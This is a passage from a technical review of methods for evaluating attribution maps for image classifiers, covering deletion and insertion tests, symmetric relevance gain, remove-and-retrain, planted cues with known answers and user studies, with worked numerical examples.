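Changing the replacement used in the test moved LRP from last place to first. Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched 18 combinations of common settings for ones that favoured a chosen method. On chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods rank first. On ImageNet, saliency ranked first under every setting for which they print scores, but its average rank over all 18 was the worst of the three, so other methods must have beaten it under other settings.

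Their remedy is to rank the methods under every reasonable setting and average the ranks. This makes it harder to pick a favourable test, but someone still has to choose the settings. Two of the three replacements in this study were noise and one was blur, so the average favours methods that do well with noise.

### Comparing with a random explanation

A ranking's score means little unless it is compared with the score of a random ranking. Jain and colleagues discovered how poorly LIME's rankings did on their ResNet-50 only because they had included a random ranking in their test.

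The random control has to be fair, however. Wang and Wang masked ImageNet photos for the network VGG-16 and found that masking random pixels lowered the class score faster than masking the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. Random pixels are scattered across the image, while Grad-CAM marks a connected area. To separate the effect of scatter from that of location, they masked random pixels among the 15,000 to 30,000 that Grad-CAM ranked highest. This lowered the score faster than either masking random pixels across the whole image or masking pixels in Grad-CAM's order, so both the location of the pixels and their scatter contribute to the drop.

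The user can easily make a fair control for a region-based explanation by keeping the same regions and shuffling the attributions among them, so the masked patches have the same kinds of shapes. If the real ranking beats all of 99 shuffled ones, the result is unlikely to be luck, since a random ranking would do this about once in 100 tries.

Passing this test shows that the ranking contains some information about what changes the score. But the test is easy to pass. Photographers usually put the subject near the centre, so a ranking that puts the regions nearest the centre first would often pass too. That makes a centre-first ranking a useful second control.

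### Why deletion tests can be circular

Deletion and insertion scores evaluate a ranking of image regions by masking the image. If the explanation also came from masking, the test may only repeat the experiment that produced it. Suppose black patches on a lawn make a classifier predict "maze" instead of "retriever". LIME with black patches gives the lawn a high attribution, and the "retriever" score also collapses when a deletion test blacks out the lawn. The two results agree even though the lawn may contain no evidence for "retriever".

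The choice of replacement also affects comparisons between methods that never mask anything. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) graded common methods, mostly based on gradients, with 40 versions of the deletion test, one for each combination of five replacements, four numbers of regions from 25 to 5,000, and two differently trained ResNet-50s. On the same 100 photos, removing the most influential regions first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the least influential first produced 23.

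Much of the disagreement comes from how quickly the score falls when regions are removed in random order. Let R be the area under the curve of the score during random removal. If the replacement is so harsh that R is only 0.10, removing the most influential regions first can lower the area by at most 0.10. If R is 0.70, that test can lower the area by up to 0.70, which makes good rankings easier to separate from bad ones, but removing the least influential regions first can raise it by at most 0.30.

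### Symmetric relevance gain

Blücher and colleagues therefore combine the two tests in a measure they call the symmetric relevance gain (SRG):

SRG = A(least influential first) − A(most influential first)

Each A is the area under the class-score curve, and R is that area for a random order. The difference A(least) − A(most) equals (A(least) − R) + (R − A(most)), the sum of the two improvements over random order. Its maximum is always 1. A random ranking scores 0 on average because reversing a random order gives another random order.

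For example, one explanation of the retriever photo from the first section ranks the head first and another ranks the body first, but both rank the lawn third and the owner last.

| Order of removal | Class score at each step | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Head, body, lawn, owner | 0.80, 0.25, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Owner, lawn, body, head | 0.80, 0.86, 0.84, 0.72, 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Body, head, lawn, owner | 0.80, 0.62, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.27 |
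| Owner, lawn, head, body | 0.80, 0.86, 0.84, 0.15, 0.01 | 0.56 |

The head-first explanation has an SRG of 0.71 − 0.18 = 0.53, and the body-first one has 0.56 − 0.27 = 0.29. The least-influential-first curves make the difference clearer, because they show how much of the score remains when only the top-ranked region is left.

With SRG, the 40 versions produced only seven rankings, which differed in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The scores also varied less. The variance of LRP's score across the versions was 0.0005, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the two one-sided measures.

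SRG doesn't help when the replacement destroys every prediction. On Telnoff and colleagues' scanned documents, quickshift's SRG would be only 0.007 if the insertion and deletion tests used the same black. Consistent results could also be wrong, since all 40 versions rely on masking and could share its faults.

Blücher and colleagues also measured part of the circularity. They estimated Shapley values for 25 regions per photo, then tested them with a simple inpainter that fills each region from the surrounding pixels. The SRG was 0.47 when the Shapley values came from the same inpainter and 0.40 when they came from the mean colour, the worst mismatch. Using the same replacement for both steps therefore raised the SRG by up to 0.07.

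Shapley values scored higher than LRP even when they used a different replacement from the test. LRP, which masks nothing, scored 0.35. Hiding one region at a time scored only 0.33 with the same replacement as the test, so matching the replacement isn't enough to ensure a high score. But the Shapley values also had the advantage of using the same 25 regions as the test, and the 0.07 doesn't include the effect of that.

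### Which step of the method matters most

Published methods usually differ in several steps at once, so a better score doesn't show which step improved it. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) split these methods into their steps and tested more than 300 combinations. They ran the tests on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with one ImageNet photo from each of 1,000 classes, which took almost a billion classifier runs.

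Every combination divided the photo into about 49 regions, using either a 7 by 7 grid or SLIC, and faded the masked regions into ImageNet's mean colour. Random masks hid each region with probability 1/2. Extreme masks hid as few or as many regions as possible, similar to KernelSHAP's default. The table gives the average SRG in percent, where "SHAP" means the regression with KernelSHAP's weights and "difference" means the average drop in score when a region is hidden. In the rows for 4,000 or more perturbed images, the ResNet-50 results used 8,000.

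| Masks | Perturbed images | Difference | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| Random | 400 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| Random | 4,000 or more | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| Extreme | 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Extreme | 400 | 9.0 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 15.0 |
| Extreme | 4,000 or more | 14.7 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 17.8 |

With thousands of random masks, the choice of formula hardly changed the scores, which ranged from 24.0 to 25.8. This is partly expected, because LIME and RISE rank regions in nearly the same order when they share enough masks, and SRG depends only on that order.

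The formula did matter with 50 random masks, where LIME and SHAP scored less than half as high as the other two. A linear model for 49 regions has 50 unknowns, including the constant, so with only 50 images it can fit every score exactly, noise included. Simple averages avoid this problem. Pihlgren and Främling also tested a fifth formula, contextual importance and utility, but only with one region hidden or one region visible at a time. All five formulas then scored the same, 13.3 with one region hidden and 14.9 with one visible.

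Random masks do better than extreme ones even for SHAP, but the SRG test may favour random masks. With 4,000 extreme masks and 49 regions, no image has between 4 and 45 regions hidden. Eight of the test's ten steps fall between the complete photo and the fully masked one, and all eight hide about 5 to 44 regions' worth of pixels. Extreme masks therefore provide no direct information about the kind of image the test depends on most.

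The results also depended on how the photo was divided and how the attributions were spread over the pixels. In the smooth version, each pixel gets an average of the regions' attributions, weighted by how strongly each region's mask affects that pixel. If one region has an attribution of 0.3 and a weight of 0.6 at a pixel, and its neighbour has an attribution of 0.1 and a weight of 0.2, the pixel gets (0.18 + 0.02)/0.8 = 0.25. The next table averages over all mask types and sample sizes.

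| Regions and scores | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one score per region | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid, smooth scores per pixel | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, one score per region | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC, smooth scores per pixel | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

These figures use a Gaussian filter to soften the masks. RISE scored 15.9 with a grid, one score per region and the simpler interpolation from its original code, so switching to SLIC and smooth scores gained 2.9 points in total. Either change alone would have gained about two.

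The three networks date from 2012 to 2015, and newer training methods can change how a network responds to flat patches. The test also used a flat colour as its replacement, the photo's mean, which is similar to the one used for the explanations. Pihlgren and Främling acknowledge that SRG is a proxy and that nobody knows whether a higher value makes a map more useful to people. Their results still make it hard to credit a new formula with an improvement if its authors also changed the regions or the masks.

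### Retraining after removal

Deletion tests give a network masked images, which are unlike any it was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove and retrain (ROAR), which addresses this problem by training a new network on the masked images.

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Remove the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, from all of them.
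3. Train a new network on the masked training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the masked test images. A large fall counts in favour of the explanations.

The procedure repeats the training five times for each method and removal level, so comparing ten methods at five levels would take 250 training runs. The result measures a method's performance over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether a particular map is right.

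The new network may also use evidence that the original ignored. Suppose a classifier recognises wolves only by the snow, and a correct map marks the snow. Once the snow is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the animal instead, so its accuracy stays high and the correct map gets a bad score. The 2018 paper notes a related problem with redundant features, where accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

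Removing pixels can also add information. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the masked image has a hole on the left or the right, and the new network can read the answer from the hole. Accuracy doesn't fall, and the good map again looks bad. They express the problem in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

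I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here x′ is the masked image, C the class and M the mask. The left side determines how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class from the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information from the mask alone. The third offsets the second if the mask is hard to recognise in the image, but it is zero if the holes have a distinctive colour. In the left-or-right example, the pixels provide no information about the class and the mask provides one bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy.

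Rong and colleagues' alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), makes missing pixels hard to detect by filling each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. They found that they could then skip the retraining without changing the results much, which reduces computation by up to 99%. The method suits scattered pixels better than whole objects, because filling a large hole this way leaves a smooth patch that may still be easy to spot.

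Song, Cha and Seo (2023) object in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that both tests favour blurry maps. They removed half the pixels from each image in a set of bird photos and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. ROAR would therefore rate the rectangle as a far better explanation than the scattered pixels, although neither contains any information about the classifier.

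They also smoothed real attribution maps with a Gaussian filter, which improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing raised one method's ROAR result to the level of two methods with smoother maps.

Smoothing a map adds no information about the classifier, so Song and colleagues argue that the improvement can't be real. But smoothing can make existing information easier to use. If a gradient map is noisy, averaging neighbouring values can give a better estimate of which area matters. The random rectangle is stronger evidence of bias, because it contains no signal to recover. This bias should affect comparisons between maps that use the same regions less than comparisons between superpixels and single pixels.

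### Planting a cue with a known answer

None of the tests so far compares the explanation with a known right answer. Researchers can try to create one by planting a cue in the training images, such as a watermark on every photo of one class, and checking whether the explanation finds it. But the network may not learn to use the cue. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on artificial images in which objects in the centre and at the edge both indicated the class. It reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An explanation that ignored the centre would have been right, but it would have failed a test that assumed the network used both.

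Zhang and colleagues therefore set the network's weights by hand. Their main network looks at patches of solid colour on a plain background, counts the pixels of each target colour and reports which colour is most common. To recognise a colour, it uses three small detectors, for red, green and blue, which each return 1 for exactly the right value and 0 otherwise:

match = max(0, I(red) + I(green) + I(blue) − 2)

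Three correct values give 3 − 2 = 1, and two give 0, so every pixel of a target colour counts equally. The network can also imitate how unpredictably a trained network responds to unfamiliar input, using extra channels that switch on for any colour outside the design.

One test of an attribution map compares each pixel's attribution a with the ground truth g, which is 1 for a relevant pixel and 0 otherwise. Precision is the share of the total attribution that falls on relevant pixels, Σ|a·g|/Σ|a|. Recall is the attribution on relevant pixels divided by the number of relevant pixels, Σ|a·g|/Σ|g|. Suppose the first two of four pixels are relevant and the attributions are 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Precision is 1.5/2.0 and recall is 1.5/2, so both are 0.75. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is also 0.75. A method passes if its F1 score is at least 0.5.

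LIME's result depended on the segmentation method. It failed with Felzenszwalb's regions, passed with quickshift and did best with SAM. When Zhang and colleagues raised the pass mark to 0.6, only the SAM version passed. The test images suit SAM unusually well because each cue is a patch of solid colour with a sharp outline. In real photos, the evidence may be a texture or a detail that spans two objects.

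Sliding-patch occlusion passed the test when the patch exactly matched the background colour, RGB (20, 20, 20), but failed when the patch was black, although a person could hardly tell the two colours apart. The network counts neither colour, so its built-in response to unfamiliar colours presumably caused the failure.

When the correct explanation is known, researchers can also check whether the deletion and insertion tests are reliable. Zhang and colleagues ranked the explanation methods by F1 score and used Spearman's correlation to compare this ranking with the rankings from those two tests.

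| Network's response to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 |

With the unpredictable response, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the true ranking. Removing that response improved both tests' agreement with the truth, but neither came close to 1, so unfamiliar images can't be the only problem. Part of the gap may come from the F1 score, which rewards equal attributions on all relevant pixels, while deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the pixels.

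If a method wrongly explains a network whose weights are known, it can't be trusted on every network. A method that correctly explains a simple network, such as one that counts colours, may still fail on a far more complex one that recognises dogs.

Wang and Wang built an even simpler case to show why agreement with human outlines is a poor test. They changed a linear model for handwritten digits so that the top left pixel contributed most to every class's score. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the share of explanations whose highest point lay on the digit fell from 100% to 0%. The explanations were still correct for each class's raw score. However, the pixel raised all the scores equally, so it didn't affect which digit the model chose, and an explanation of the softmax probabilities should give it no importance.

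Users can also plant a cue, such as a watermark, in their own kind of classifier, if they first check that the network learned it. To check, they can add the watermark to photos of other classes and count how often the label changes. If it changes in 95 of 100 photos, the watermark clearly affects the label, and an explanation of those photos should rank it near the top. If it changes in only three, a map that gives the watermark little weight may well be right.

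### Finding out whether the maps help people

A correct map is of little use if nobody can act on it. Most of the user studies in earlier sections measured which picture people preferred or found clearer. Shitole and colleagues instead tested whether explanations helped people predict the network's behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could discover a fault in the wolf classifier, which relied on snow. That study had no comparison group, so some participants may have noticed the snow because they looked at the photos for longer.

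Showing that maps improve decisions is harder, and the results are mixed. Pihlgren and Främling cite 2021 work by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen as evidence that attribution maps help people and AI perform better together on some tasks. Re Depaolini and Hasson cite a 2023 study by Boyd and colleagues in which maps similar to Grad-CAM's didn't change people's decisions about whether images were real or fake. That result may not apply to LIME, because Grad-CAM uses the network's internals and LIME doesn't. People might also respond differently to named objects than to a coloured overlay.

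A good study would randomly divide people into three groups, who see the classifier's prediction with no map, with the real map, or with a map whose attributions have been shuffled among the same regions. Suppose they judge whether the prediction is correct, and are right 70% of the time with no map, 80% with the real map and 79% with the shuffled map. Almost all of the improvement then came from having a map at all, perhaps because it made people look more carefully. If the shuffled map had given 71%, most of the improvement would have come from the content of the real map.

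Such a result would still apply only to that task and those people. A map that outlines the dog may help someone check the label "retriever" even if the classifier based that label on the lawn. A correct map can also fail to help, because the classifier may rely on a texture that the person looking at the map can't interpret.
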